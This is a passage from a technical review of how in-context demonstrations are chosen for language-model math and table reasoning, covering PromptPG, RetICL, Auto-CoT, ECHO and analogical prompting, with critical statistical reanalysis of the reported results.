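The comparison of PromptPG with simpler rules used 1,000 development problems, with two demonstrations per problem and three runs per rule. The ± figures are standard deviations over the runs.

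| How the two demonstrations were chosen | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 65.2 ± 4.01 |
| Same question type as the query | 66.2 ± 0.60 |
| Same answer type | 67.9 ± 0.38 |
| Same school grade | 67.9 ± 1.87 |
| Largest tables | 64.0 ± 0.42 |
| Longest questions | 68.2 ± 0.26 |
| The two best of 20 when tried singly, the same for every query | 66.9 ± 0.00 |
| Nearest neighbours | 68.2 ± 0.29 |
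| PromptPG | 70.9 ± 1.27 |

PromptPG beat nearest-neighbour retrieval by 2.7 points. With 1,000 problems, the unpaired standard error of this gap is about 2 points, so this is weak evidence that PromptPG is better. The ± figures are smaller because they leave out the variation from which problems are in the set. Lu and colleagues also explored PromptPG's settings on development problems, which probably raises its score a little. Using four random demonstrations instead of two gave 67.7%, about the same as choosing two by similarity.

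On the test set, PromptPG averaged 68.23% over three runs (68.85, 65.63 and 70.22), and random selection averaged 62.92% (59.85, 63.52 and 65.39). The worst PromptPG run barely beat the best random one. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, according to a t-test on these six scores. Accuracy improved greatly on questions with decimal answers (from 63.58% to 74.16%) and yes-or-no answers (from 61.19% to 72.81%), but not on questions whose answer is an entry in the table. Lu and colleagues give no test-set score for nearest neighbours.

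For the birthday problem, PromptPG chose a question about which of two options changes a phone's price more, and one about the cost of 2.5 kilograms of oval beads. GPT-3 then answered correctly. Lu and colleagues say that these demonstrations call for similar mathematical abilities, but neither solution subtracts one table entry from another. The nearest-neighbour prompt also had a price-times-weight problem, so the main difference was that it paired this with a stem-and-leaf plot instead of the phone problem. A simpler explanation that fits is that the stem-and-leaf plot did harm and the phone problem did not.

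### RetICL

PromptPG scores each candidate separately, so it can choose two demonstrations that repeat each other. Scarlatos and Lan (2023), in *RetICL*, built a selector that picks them one after another, taking into account what is already in the prompt. Its core is an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary called its state. With x as the embedding of the query and e₁, …, eₜ as the embeddings of the demonstrations so far, the state is

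h₀ = tanh(Wₓx + bₓ), then hₜ = LSTM(h₀; e₁, …, eₜ).

Each remaining problem e in the pool gets the score hₜᵀWₐe, where Wₐ is a trained matrix, and problems already in the prompt get a score of minus infinity. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The selector samples from these probabilities during training and picks the highest-scoring problem at each step at test time.

The reward is the average of two scores. The first is +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second is 2c − 1, where c is the model's confidence, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words of its own solution. The average simplifies to c after a correct answer and c − 1 after a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.9 for a correct answer and −0.1 for a wrong one. At 0.6, it is 0.6 or −0.4.

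Scarlatos and Lan reason that a confident correct solution probably reflects real understanding, while a confident wrong one may contain only an arithmetic slip. But a model that copies an unsuitable method from a demonstration may also be confident, and the penalty under this rule would be small, a drawback they do not discuss.

The selector was trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far one update can move the probabilities. It chose examples from a pool of 200. Training made 50 passes over 5,000 problems, so a run could take 250,000 model calls, about fifty times as many as PromptPG's. The answering model was Codex, which was free at the time. The same run on GPT-3 models would have cost an estimated 2,500 dollars or less.

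The comparison used two demonstrations per prompt. In testing, each method could choose them from the whole training set. QASC, the third dataset, has science questions with eight options each. The table gives the accuracy on each dataset, and its last column gives the number of different demonstrations each method used across each test, with the datasets in the same order.

| Method | TabMWP | GSM8K | QASC | Different demonstrations used |
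| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, average of three draws | 72.04 | 57.19 | 70.41 | 11,203 / 2,153 / 1,635 |
| Nearest neighbours | 88.95 | 59.74 | 61.99 | 10,003 / 1,883 / 964 |
| Most complex solutions | 63.80 | 54.66 | 74.19 | 281 / 13 / 3 |
| PromptPG | 73.43 | 56.94 | 73.65 | 7 / 8 / 2 |
| LSTM classifier | 77.21 | 64.82 | 69.65 | 13 / 4 / 8 |
| RetICL | 88.58 | 66.11 | 76.13 | 407 / 97 / 135 |
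| "Exhaustive": any of 100 prompts succeeds | 98.30 | 97.95 | 98.49 | 37 / 47 / 36 |

The LSTM classifier resembles RetICL in structure but is trained without trial and error. It learns to predict whether Codex will succeed with a given prompt, using 20 random prompts for each training problem and Codex's result on each.

RetICL and nearest-neighbour retrieval score about the same on TabMWP, given a standard error of about 0.4 points on each score. RetICL therefore gained nothing there over a method that needs no training, although training it takes up to 250,000 model calls. On GSM8K it beat nearest neighbours by 6.4 points, far more than chance would explain. Nearest neighbours beat random selection by only 2.6 points on GSM8K, close to the 2.2 that Jie and Lu measured with the same model. On QASC, nearest neighbours scored 8.4 points below random selection, because Codex copied the answers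 of similar questions.

### Repeated questions in TabMWP

Scarlatos and Lan attribute the strength of nearest neighbours on TabMWP to near-duplicates, which are common there and rare in GSM8K. TabMWP's statistics support this explanation. Its 38,431 problems contain only 28,876 different question texts, so at least 9,555 problems repeat another problem's question word for word. Lu and colleagues removed a problem as redundant only if its table, question and answer all matched another's. The dataset also contains pairs that differ in a name or a number, which this count leaves out.

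In a map of the embeddings, TabMWP's problems fell into separate clusters, such as yes-or-no questions about schedules, questions about whether someone has enough money, and questions about the mean of a list. A query's nearest neighbour came from its own cluster. GSM8K's problems had no clear clusters.

Examples from the same cluster as the query do not always lead to a correct answer. In one query, the solver must use a stem-and-leaf plot of pairs of shoes per store to find how many stores have at least 30 but fewer than 40 pairs. This requires counting the leaves in one row, and the answer is 2. The two nearest neighbours are also about pairs of shoes per store, but their ranges run from 50 to 100 and from 24 to 46, so their solutions count leaves across several rows. Codex counted across two rows and answered 5. RetICL instead picked a problem about the cost of hand lotion and a barrette,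 then one about a plot of rotten tomatoes per barrel with a range of 70 to 80. The tomato problem shares hardly any subject matter with the query, but its solution counts one row, and Codex got the answer right.

In a similar case from GSM8K, Marcus is half Leo's age and five years younger than Deanna, who is 26, and the task is to find Leo's age. The nearest neighbours were two other age problems with different calculations, and with these examples Codex answered 31. RetICL chose a problem about bags of flour and another about songs, both of which define some quantities as multiples or offsets of others. Codex then correctly answered 42. This was partly luck, because its solution stated the relation between Marcus and Deanna backwards but still subtracted.

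These cases suggest that RetICL matches solution methods, but the number of different demonstrations it used on GSM8K suggests its gain may also have another source. Scarlatos and Lan retrained RetICL with parts removed, using 1,000 training problems to save time. The TabMWP scores below come from 1,000 test problems, with the number of different demonstrations used in brackets.

| Version of RetICL | TabMWP | GSM8K |
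| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete, 1,000 training problems | 87.30 (159) | 65.96 (34) |
| No confidence in the reward | 86.00 (84) | 64.67 (20) |
| No memory of earlier choices | 85.10 (120) | 63.91 (38) |
| No bonus for varied choices | 79.90 (15) | 62.77 (6) |
| Plain REINFORCE instead of PPO | 74.90 (6) | 61.94 (14) |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 85.30 (104) | 66.19 (5) |
| No trainable prefix on the embeddings | 88.40 (163) | 66.26 (3) |
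| No prefix, pool of 20 in training | 84.50 (76) | 61.87 (58) |
| No prefix, all remaining problems as the training pool | 85.50 (122) | 65.88 (58) |

One version of RetICL used only three different demonstrations for all 1,319 GSM8K questions and scored 66.26%, slightly more than the full RetICL, which used 97. The LSTM classifier used four and scored 64.82%. Adapting the demonstrations to each query therefore added nothing measurable on GSM8K. Finding a few demonstrations that work well for Codex on nearly every problem is what helped, so training the selector was in effect a search for a good fixed prompt. On TabMWP, the choice for each query mattered. Versions that used 15 or fewer demonstrations scored below 80%, and those that used 76 or more scored at least 84.5%.

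RetICL's two main innovations are its memory of earlier choices and its confidence reward. Removing them lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.2 points, about as much as chance could produce with these test sets. The bonus for varied choices and the training algorithm mattered more on TabMWP. When Scarlatos and Lan tried up to five demonstrations on GSM8K, RetICL stayed ahead but did not improve, and the simpler methods narrowed the gap.

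### Why the two papers disagree

Lu and colleagues and Scarlatos and Lan both tested random selection, nearest neighbours and PromptPG on TabMWP, with two demonstrations each time. Their results differ widely:

| | Lu and colleagues | Scarlatos and Lan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering model | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | Codex (code-davinci-002) |
| Scoring program | The official one | A corrected one |
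| Pool that nearest neighbours searched | Not stated | 23,059 training problems |
| Gain of nearest neighbours over random | 3.0 points (development) | 16.9 points (test) |
| Gain of PromptPG over random | 5.7 (development), 5.3 (test) | 1.4 points (test) |

Scarlatos and Lan attribute most of the disagreement about PromptPG to scoring. The official scoring program uses hand-written patterns to extract the answer from the model's text. They found that on multiple-choice problems these patterns led the program to mark some wrong answers as right and some right answers as wrong, so they wrote their own.

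However, errors in multiple-choice scoring cannot explain most of PromptPG's original gain. Lu and colleagues report that PromptPG raised accuracy from 60.76% to 66.17% on free-text questions and from 69.09% to 74.11% on multiple-choice questions. Free-text questions make up 74.7% of the set, so they account for about 4.0 of the 5.3 points gained. The official scoring of free-text answers also has faults. In one problem about miniature golf, GPT-3 correctly wrote that Hugo took 9 more strokes than Anita, but the scoring program recorded its answer as 137. Part of PromptPG's gain could therefore come from demonstrations that led GPT-3 to write its answers in a form the program could read.

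PromptPG's training method is a more likely cause. Plain REINFORCE uses the raw reward, +1 or −1. If the model gets most problems right anyway, most draws earn +1, so whichever candidates come up early gain probability and are drawn more often, even if they are no better than the others. A baseline corrects this by subtracting the reward expected for that problem, so a correct answer to an easy problem changes little. In RetICL's ablation, plain REINFORCE ended up using six demonstrations and scored 74.9% on TabMWP, while the version with a baseline used 104 and scored 85.3%. PromptPG has no baseline, and in Scarlatos and Lan's rerun it used seven demonstrations for 7,686 problems. Its prompt had become almost fixed, and how well such a prompt works depends on the starting candidates. Lu and colleagues' three runs spanned 4.6 points, so a gain of 1.4 in one rerun with another model does not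 strongly contradict their result.

The size of the nearest-neighbour gain probably depends most on the pool of candidate examples. Lu and colleagues do not state, in the paper or its appendix, which pool their nearest neighbours came from. PromptPG had 20 candidates, and the published TabMWP code also uses 20 at test time. If a type of question makes up 1% of the collection, the full training set holds about 230 examples of it, but a random set of 20 has only an 18% chance of holding at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰).

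Two details suggest that their nearest neighbours came from a small set like that. For the birthday problem, a simple comparison of two counts, the retrieved demonstration was a stem-and-leaf plot, although a training set of 23,059 problems should contain many closer matches. Nearest neighbours also scored exactly as well as choosing the longest questions, which would be surprising if every query had a near-duplicate to copy from. Scarlatos and Lan found that nearest neighbours no longer matched RetICL when the pool was cut to 0.1% of the training problems, about 23 for TabMWP. They suggest that such a small pool had too few very similar problems.

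Scoring can explain little of this difference. Only a quarter of the problems are multiple choice, so the official program could hide a 14-point gain only by distorting the comparison on those problems by about 55 points. The change of model may explain some of the difference, because Codex may be better than GPT-3 at following a similar example. Running GPT-3 with nearest neighbours from the full training set would separate the two explanations.

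### The 98% bound

Scarlatos and Lan gave Codex 100 prompts for each problem in TabMWP and GSM8K, each with a different single demonstration, and counted the problem as solved if any of the 100 answers was correct. The result, in the last row of the results table for RetICL, seems to show that choosing demonstrations well could solve almost every problem in both datasets. They conclude that selection methods have much room to improve.

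That rule also counts problems solved by luck. If a model has probability p of solving a problem with an arbitrary demonstration, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. For p = 0.04 this is 98.3%. A problem that Codex gets right once in 25 tries would almost always count as solved, even if no demonstration helped more than any other. Codex gave its most probable answer each time instead of sampling, but 100 different prompts still produce varied answers.

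Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse. A blind guess on QASC is right one time in eight, so the chance that 100 guesses are all wrong is about one in 600,000. The 98.49% on QASC is therefore about what guessing alone would achieve. The same applies to the quarter of TabMWP that is multiple choice.

When Yan and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B 45 times, it answered all but 52 GSM8K questions correctly at least once. Under the "any prompt succeeds" rule it would score 96%, against an average of 67.7% per run, with fewer than half as many attempts as Codex had. A fair bound would choose the best demonstration for each problem on one set of attempts and score that choice on new attempts, for instance with the problem reworded. Still, Codex failed all 100 times on about 17 of 1,000 TabMWP problems and 27 GSM8K problems, so single demonstrations from that pool could not solve them.

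### Table reasoning in 2025 and 2026

On the TabMWP leaderboard, GPT-4 passed the crowd workers' score of 90.22% in April 2023. It scored 90.81% with eight demonstrations that included worked solutions, and 96.93% when it wrote programs. Chameleon, a system that let GPT-4 call outside tools, reached 98.78% that month. *TableMind++* (2026) tests more recent models by asking them directly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 98.03%, the open model Qwen2.5-72B 97.45%, GPT-5 96.12% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 95.89%. GPT-5 missed about 300 of the 7,686 test problems and DeepSeek-R1 about 150, so no method of choosing demonstrations can raise their scores much.

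Small models still have room to improve. Qwen3-8B scored 60.86% in the same test, little more than GPT-3 had without demonstrations. Training it for one pass on 200 synthetic solutions, which show a model planning and running code on a table, raised its score to 68.42%. So little training is unlikely to teach much arithmetic, so the model had probably lost some points because of how it laid out its answers. The full TableMind++ system, which adds reinforcement learning and a search over several plans to the same 8B model, reached 99.57%.

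TableMind++ also uses retrieval, but to judge its own plans. The system stores its correct and incorrect solutions to the training problems. For a new query, it writes 16 candidate plans and retrieves the five stored problems whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A parser then reduces each plan to a list of operations, such as filter, group and aggregate, dropping column names and numbers. The system counts how many insertions, deletions or substitutions separate each candidate from the nearest correct plan and from the nearest incorrect one. It keeps the half of the candidates that are closest to correct plans and farthest from incorrect ones. Removing this step lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on TabMWP and 2.5 points on FinQA, a set of financial questions.

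In practice, nearest-neighbour retrieval remains common for tables. The system in *Agentic LLMs for Question Answering over Tabular Data* (2025) translates questions into SQL, the database query language. It draws examples from a pool of 25 hand-picked questions with their SQL, covering patterns such as filtering, grouping and joining tables, and adds the two closest to the new question by cosine similarity to the prompt. A pool this small can rarely hold a near-duplicate of the new question, so the examples mostly show how to write a query of the right kind.

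*Utilizing Training Data to Improve LLM Reasoning for Tabular Understanding* (Gao, Chen and Sun, 2025) compares retrieved solutions with retrieved advice. A model answers a few thousand training questions. For each one it gets wrong, it writes a short hint on how to avoid the mistake, such as not processing dates in Python when their format varies. The system keeps the hint only if the model then answers that question correctly. For a new query, it retrieves hints whose tables and questions resemble the query's. The tests used WikiTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, and TabFact, where the model judges whether a statement agrees with a table.

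| Added to the prompt | WikiTQ, GPT-4o-mini | WikiTQ, GPT-4o | TabFact, GPT-4o-mini | TabFact, GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 73.86 | 76.25 | 87.02 | 92.20 |
| Random hints | 73.24 | 76.53 | 87.15 | 92.17 |
| Hints from similar problems | 75.84 | 77.95 | 89.25 | 93.34 |
| A similar solved problem | 74.39 | 78.12 | 83.37 | 93.21 |
| Similar hints and a solved problem | 72.50 | 78.27 | 78.34 | 93.75 |

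Hints from similar problems raised accuracy in all four columns, while random hints never raised it by more than 0.3 points. Gao and colleagues report using 500 test questions for such comparisons, which gives a standard error of 1 to 2 points, so each gain could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini's score on TabFact fell from 87.02% to 78.34% when a solved problem and hints were added together, a drop too large to be chance. Gao and colleagues attribute it to the longer prompt, but they tested random hints and not random solved problems, so the cause could be length or misleading content. GPT-4o's score did not fall with the same additions.

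In *EdgeLM*, Omidvartehrani, Daviran and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent challenge to choosing the most similar examples for tables. They worked on five data-cleaning tasks, none of which needs arithmetic: spotting wrong cells, matching records that describe the same thing, matching columns, filling in missing values and flagging unusual records. They argue that if all the nearest examples have the same label, those examples strengthen the model's first guess and do not show what would make the other label correct.

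EdgeLM therefore fills the prompt with five examples near the query. Some have different labels from one another, and the rest are ones that the same model got wrong without demonstrations. The table shows the average F1 score over the five tasks. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases found.

| Model | No examples | Random | Balanced labels | Most similar | EdgeLM |
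| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.457 | 0.563 | 0.573 | 0.624 | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.394 | 0.528 | 0.547 | 0.668 | 0.743 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.492 | 0.562 | 0.575 | 0.608 | 0.674 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.532 | 0.615 | 0.621 | 0.736 | 0.769 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.697 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.870 | 0.896 |

Similar examples beat random ones on average for every model, and EdgeLM scored a further 0.026 to 0.075 higher. In one of the few exceptions, random examples did best at filling in missing values with Mistral Nemo, scoring 0.524 against 0.502 for both similarity and EdgeLM.

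EdgeLM's tasks have a short list of possible labels, so a similar case with a different answer is easy to define. Two word problems nearly always have different numerical answers, so the closest equivalent would be a similar story that needs a different operation. EdgeLM's other part, which uses examples the model gets wrong, applies more directly to word problems, since a program can find such examples in any pool with stored answers. EdgeLM shows each one with the model's wrong prediction followed by the correct label. Using these corrected errors for all five examples in the prompt beat random examples on all five tasks, by between 0.049 and 0.300.

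## When the retrieved or self-written solutions are wrong

EdgeLM could turn the model's mistakes into demonstrations because its pool held the correct label for each one. Many question collections have no stored answers, and paying people to write worked solutions is expensive. A cheap substitute is to have the language model solve the pool's questions zero-shot and use its solutions. Some of those solutions will be wrong, and text similarity then determines which queries get them.

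Human-written pools contain mistakes too, as AQuA's outdated solutions showed. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) reports that both human-written and model-written demonstrations can contain irrelevant and inaccurate steps. But a model's mistakes are worse as demonstrations, because the model that wrote them is often the one that answers the query and is prone to the same errors.

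### Retrieval from a pool the model solved itself

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, assumed they had only the test questions and no training set. For each query, they retrieved the eight other test questions with the highest cosine similarity to it. GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) solved each one after the instruction "Let's think step by step", and these solutions went into the prompt. The baseline used eight other test questions chosen at random, also solved by GPT-3 in this way. On GSM8K and AQuA, both methods used training problems with human-written solutions instead.

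| | MultiArith, solutions by GPT-3 | GSM8K, solutions by people | AQuA, solutions by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot with the same instruction | 78.7 | 40.7 | 33.5 |
| Fixed hand-written demonstrations | 91.7 | 46.9 | 35.8 |
| Random selection | 86.2 | 47.6 | 36.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 82.8 | 48.0 | 39.7 |

Retrieval did worse than random selection on MultiArith and better on GSM8K and AQuA. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that wrong solutions caused the loss on MultiArith. The table alone is weak evidence for that. The 3.4-point gap on MultiArith is about 1.6 standard errors in an unpaired comparison, the 3.5-point gap on AQuA amounts to nine questions, and the 0.4-point gap on GSM8K amounts to five. The comparison also changes both the dataset and the source of the solutions.

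A second analysis is more convincing. Zero-shot, GPT-3 had failed 128 of the 600 MultiArith questions. With retrieved demonstrations it still failed 46.9% of these, and with random ones only 25.8%. The gap of 21 points is more than three standard errors. Combining these rates with the overall accuracies gives the number of wrong answers in each group:

| | 128 questions GPT-3 failed zero-shot | 472 questions it solved zero-shot | All 600 |
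| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong with nearest neighbours | 60 | 43 | 103 |
| Wrong with random selection | 33 | 50 | 83 |

Retrieval did worse than random selection only on the questions that GPT-3 had got wrong. Copying would produce this pattern. If the model handles similar questions in the same way, its solutions to the retrieved questions will contain the mistake it would make on the query, and including them in the prompt makes that mistake more likely.

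In one example, a chef has to cook 15 potatoes, has already cooked 8, and needs 9 minutes for each. The question is how long the rest will take, so the answer is 7 × 9 = 63 minutes. The retrieved questions have the same story with different numbers.

| Problem | Correct answer | What GPT-3 wrote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieved: 9 potatoes, 7 cooked, 3 minutes each | 2 × 3 = 6 | 7 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 21 |
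| Retrieved: 13 potatoes, 5 cooked, 6 minutes each | 8 × 6 = 48 | 30 + 48 = 78 |
| Query, after the retrieved problems | 7 × 9 = 63 | 8 × 9 + 7 × 9 = 135 |
| Query, after random problems | 7 × 9 = 63 | 7 × 9 = 63 |

Both stored solutions give the time for all the potatoes instead of just the rest. The first also adds 21 and 6 incorrectly, since the sum is 27. GPT-3 made the same mistake about "the rest" on the query. With random demonstrations it read "the rest" correctly, even though at least one of those was also wrong, in a way unrelated to the potato problem. In that demonstration, adults pay 5 dollars for a meal and children eat free. GPT-3 calculated 35 dollars for seven adults, then added the eight children to get 43.

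Zhang and colleagues call this effect misleading by similarity. Near-duplicates of the query doubled accuracy on MathQA, where the model could copy a stored solution that was usually right. The potato questions are also near-duplicates, but the solution the model copied was wrong. The term also fits the geometry and stem-and-leaf cases described earlier, in which the demonstration was correct but its method did not suit the query. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes reasoning models copying steps from correct demonstrations.

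### Why the wrong solutions come in groups

GPT-3's mistakes were concentrated among similar questions, so retrieval can pick up more of them than random selection does. Zhang and colleagues divided the 600 questions into eight clusters with k-means, which groups questions whose embeddings are close together. GPT-3's zero-shot error rate was 52.3% in the worst cluster, compared with 21.3% overall. The mistakes were also concentrated in a few clusters on other datasets and with other numbers of clusters.

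Suppose a query belongs to the worst cluster and all eight of its neighbours do too. If each is wrong with probability 0.523, the expected number of wrong demonstrations is 8 × 0.523 = 4.2. With random selection from the whole set it is 8 × 0.213 = 1.7. The chance that at least half of the eight are wrong differs much more, as the binomial formula shows:

| Source of the eight demonstrations | Expected number wrong | Chance that four or more are wrong |
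| --- | --- | --- |
| The worst cluster | 4.2 | 69% |
| The whole set | 1.7 | 7% |

The calculation treats the eight demonstrations as independent, so it probably understates the problem for retrieval. The closest neighbours within a cluster resemble one another even more than the cluster's other members do, and GPT-3 made the same mistake on both potato questions.

### Auto-CoT

Zhang and colleagues designed a method, Auto-CoT, that keeps similar questions out of the same prompt:

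1. An embedding model embeds all the questions, and k-means divides them into as many clusters as the prompt has demonstrations, usually eight.
2. In each cluster, the program starts with the question closest to the centre, and the language model solves it zero-shot.
3. The program accepts the solution if the question has at most 60 tokens and the working has at most five steps. On arithmetic sets other than AQuA, the final answer must also appear in the working.
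4. If the solution fails this filter, the program moves on to the next closest question.
5. The accepted solutions, one per cluster, form a fixed prompt for every query in the dataset.

The worst cluster can now supply only one of the eight demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues argue that if all the errors lie in one cluster, the chance that all eight are correct is better than 87.5%, but this is incorrect. Under their assumption, at least seven of the eight are certain to be correct, and the chance that all eight are correct depends on the bad cluster's error rate. At an error rate of 52.3%, it is only 47.7%. The argument still holds, since one unrelated mistake in a prompt seems to do little damage.

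The table shows Auto-CoT's accuracy with GPT-3 on the six arithmetic sets, averaged over three runs. AddSub consists of addition and subtraction problems, and SingleEq of problems that can be solved with one equation. The hand-written prompts and their scores come from Wei and colleagues. The last three rows give the number of wrong solutions among the demonstrations in a prompt. Each prompt has eight demonstrations, or four on AQuA. The first of these rows is calculated from GPT-3's zero-shot error rate, and the other two are averages over three runs.

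| | MultiArith | GSM8K | AddSub | AQuA | SingleEq | SVAMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, zero-shot | 78.7 | 40.7 | 74.7 | 33.5 | 78.7 | 63.7 |
| Accuracy, hand-written demonstrations | 91.7 | 46.9 | 81.3 | 35.8 | 86.6 | 68.9 |
| Accuracy, Auto-CoT | 92.0 | 47.9 | 84.8 | 36.5 | 87.0 | 69.5 |
| Wrong solutions expected from a random draw | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
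| Wrong solutions, clustering without the filter | 1.3 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Wrong solutions, clustering with the filter | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Auto-CoT matched the hand-written prompts on all six sets without anyone writing a solution. With Codex, it scored higher on GSM8K (62.8% vs. 59.4%) and AddSub (91.9% vs. 84.6%) but lower on MultiArith (93.2% vs. 96.8%).

The rows of wrong solutions make it less clear why Auto-CoT works. Clustering alone left about as many mistakes in the prompt as a random draw would, and on AddSub it left more than twice as many. The length filter removed most of them, presumably because GPT-3 is more often right when a question is short and its solution takes few steps. Auto-CoT beat random selection on MultiArith, 92.0% to 86.2%, but only Auto-CoT used the filter, so we cannot credit the whole gain to variety.

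Choosing typical questions also contributed to the gain. In one test, Zhang and colleagues allowed only correct demonstrations and varied which question they took from each cluster. Accuracy on MultiArith was 93.7% with the question nearest the centre, 89.2% with a random one and 88.7% with the farthest. Fu and colleagues also found that typical problems beat random ones on MultiArith.

Auto-CoT needs the whole list of questions in advance, but Zhang and colleagues also tried a version for questions that arrive 30 at a time. The model solves the first batch zero-shot, stores the results, and builds its demonstrations for each later batch from everything stored so far. From the second batch on, this version was about as accurate on MultiArith as the hand-written prompt.

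### Which mistakes do harm

A wrong demonstration does not always lead to a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of wrong demonstrations in MultiArith prompts. Accuracy did not fall much when the demonstrations came from different clusters, even with half of them wrong, but it fell more when they came from the query's own cluster. This is better evidence for misleading by similarity than the retrieval scores, because the number of mistakes stayed the same and only their resemblance to the query changed.

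The kind of mistake matters as well. In a separate test, the team started from the hand-written prompt for MultiArith, which scored 91.7%, and shuffled one component among the demonstrations:

| Shuffled component | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 91.7 |
| Questions | 73.8 |
| Working | 43.8 |
| Final answers | 17.0 |

Attaching a solution to the wrong question lowered accuracy by 18 points, while attaching the wrong final answer to the working lowered it by 75. GPT-3 seems to have learned from the prompt that the answer need not follow from the steps. In the potato demonstrations, the answer does follow from the steps, but the solution is based on a misreading of the question. That kind of error does little harm unless the query is easy to misread in the same way.

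GPT-3 produced mismatches of this kind on its own. In one problem, Wendy bakes 4 cupcakes and 29 cookies, takes 24 home and sells the other 9. GPT-3's solution restates the question twice, gives an equation without solving it, and answers 29. With this solution as a demonstration in the prompt, GPT-3 made similar errors on a problem about potatoes. It restated the question with the wrong numbers, wrote an equation that could not determine the answer, and answered 72 instead of 48. Auto-CoT guards against this by requiring the answer to appear in the working.

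### Revising the solutions against each other

Auto-CoT avoids similar demonstrations because some may be wrong. In *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought*, Jin and Lu (2024) instead tried to repair the solutions with a method called ECHO. They argue that demonstrations from different clusters may be barely relevant to the query, and that solutions written separately follow inconsistent patterns.

ECHO begins like Auto-CoT: it clusters the questions and generates zero-shot solutions, with the same limits on length. It then picks one demonstration at random, has the model solve that question again with all the other demonstrations as examples in shuffled order, and replaces the old solution with the new one. One round does this once for every demonstration. ECHO can start with more clusters than the final prompt needs, so that the demonstrations it discards can still influence the solutions in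 the ones it keeps.

One of the SVAMP problems in the paper shows both the benefit and the risk. Danny found 30 wrappers at the park and now has 57 in his collection, and the question is how many he had at first. The model's first solution added the numbers and got 87. After one round it subtracted and got the correct answer, 27, which it still gave after five rounds. After 32 rounds the solution had shrunk to a single tangled equation that gave 44.

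Jin and Lu tested ECHO mainly on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table shows accuracies for four of the six arithmetic sets and the average over all six. The ECHO row comes from four rounds with about 20 demonstrations, the most that fit in the prompt.

| | MultiArith | GSM8K | AQuA | SVAMP | Average of six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot with "Let's think step by step" | 84.2 | 74.5 | 54.3 | 78.5 | 77.3 |
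| Hand-written demonstrations | 98.3 | 77.9 | 56.7 | 81.5 | 82.1 |
| Auto-CoT | 96.0 | 76.2 | 52.4 | 82.6 | 80.8 |
| ECHO, four rounds | 97.2 | 76.9 | 59.1 | 85.4 | 83.1 |

ECHO's lead over Auto-CoT averages 2.3 points. This is probably somewhat overstated, because Jin and Lu found the best number of rounds by comparing scores on the same benchmarks. On the open model Mixtral-8x7B, ECHO averaged 80.2% on the arithmetic sets, compared with 77.4% for Auto-CoT.

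Jin and Lu then tested whether ECHO also suffers from misleading by similarity. They took eight demonstrations from the centres of different clusters, at random, or from the query's own cluster. As the demonstrations became more alike, Auto-CoT did worse and ECHO did better, which suggests that after revision the benefit of a related problem can outweigh the risk of copying its mistakes. But with a single round of revision, ECHO did best with random demonstrations, and Jin and Lu warn that very similar ones can lead it to overfit. They report the comparison only as a chart, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

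Revision did not make all the solutions correct. On AQuA, two of ECHO's four demonstrations had wrong answers, yet ECHO scored higher than the hand-written demonstrations, whose answers were all right. Jin and Lu conclude that the pattern of reasoning shared by the demonstrations matters more than whether each one is correct. AQuA's 254 questions are limited evidence for that conclusion, since even the best ECHO score there is only 2.4 points above the hand-written prompt, or about six questions.

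Consistency did not prevent a loss of accuracy when Jin and Lu mixed GSM8K with StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. ECHO's prompt contained three word problems and five yes-or-no questions, and accuracy on GSM8K was 74.2%, compared with 78.1% when all the demonstrations came from GSM8K.

### Problems the model writes itself

All of these methods take at least their questions from a real collection. In analogical prompting, introduced by Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, the model invents both the problems and the solutions. The prompt contains the query and an instruction to recall a few relevant and diverse problems, describe each one and explain its solution, and then solve the query. The model does all this in one answer. Three to five invented problems worked best.

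For example, a query gives 2 and 30 as the second and ninth terms of an arithmetic sequence and asks for the fiftieth. The model first writes an easier problem, with a first term of 3 and a common difference of 4, and finds that the tenth term is 3 + 9 × 4 = 39. It then applies the same formula to the query. The common difference is (30 − 2) / 7 = 4, the first term is −2, and the fiftieth is −2 + 49 × 4 = 194.

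When the model writes its own demonstrations, each query gets examples made for it, without a pool, an embedding model or human-written solutions. With GPT-3.5-turbo, Yasunaga and colleagues report 77.8% on GSM8K for this method, compared with 76.7% for five fixed demonstrations and 75.8% for zero-shot prompting with "Let's think step by step". On MATH, the scores were 37.3%, 34.9% and 33.9%, in the same order.

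Yasunaga and colleagues also compared invented problems with retrieved ones on GSM8K. The largest model scored 61% with its own problems and 57% with problems retrieved from the training set, a lead of only about two standard errors on the full test set. Smaller models did better with retrieval, because a weak model cannot write a sound problem and solve it. Yasunaga and colleagues also read the invented problems used for 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and found that some were irrelevant or had incorrect solutions.

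### Relevant or random

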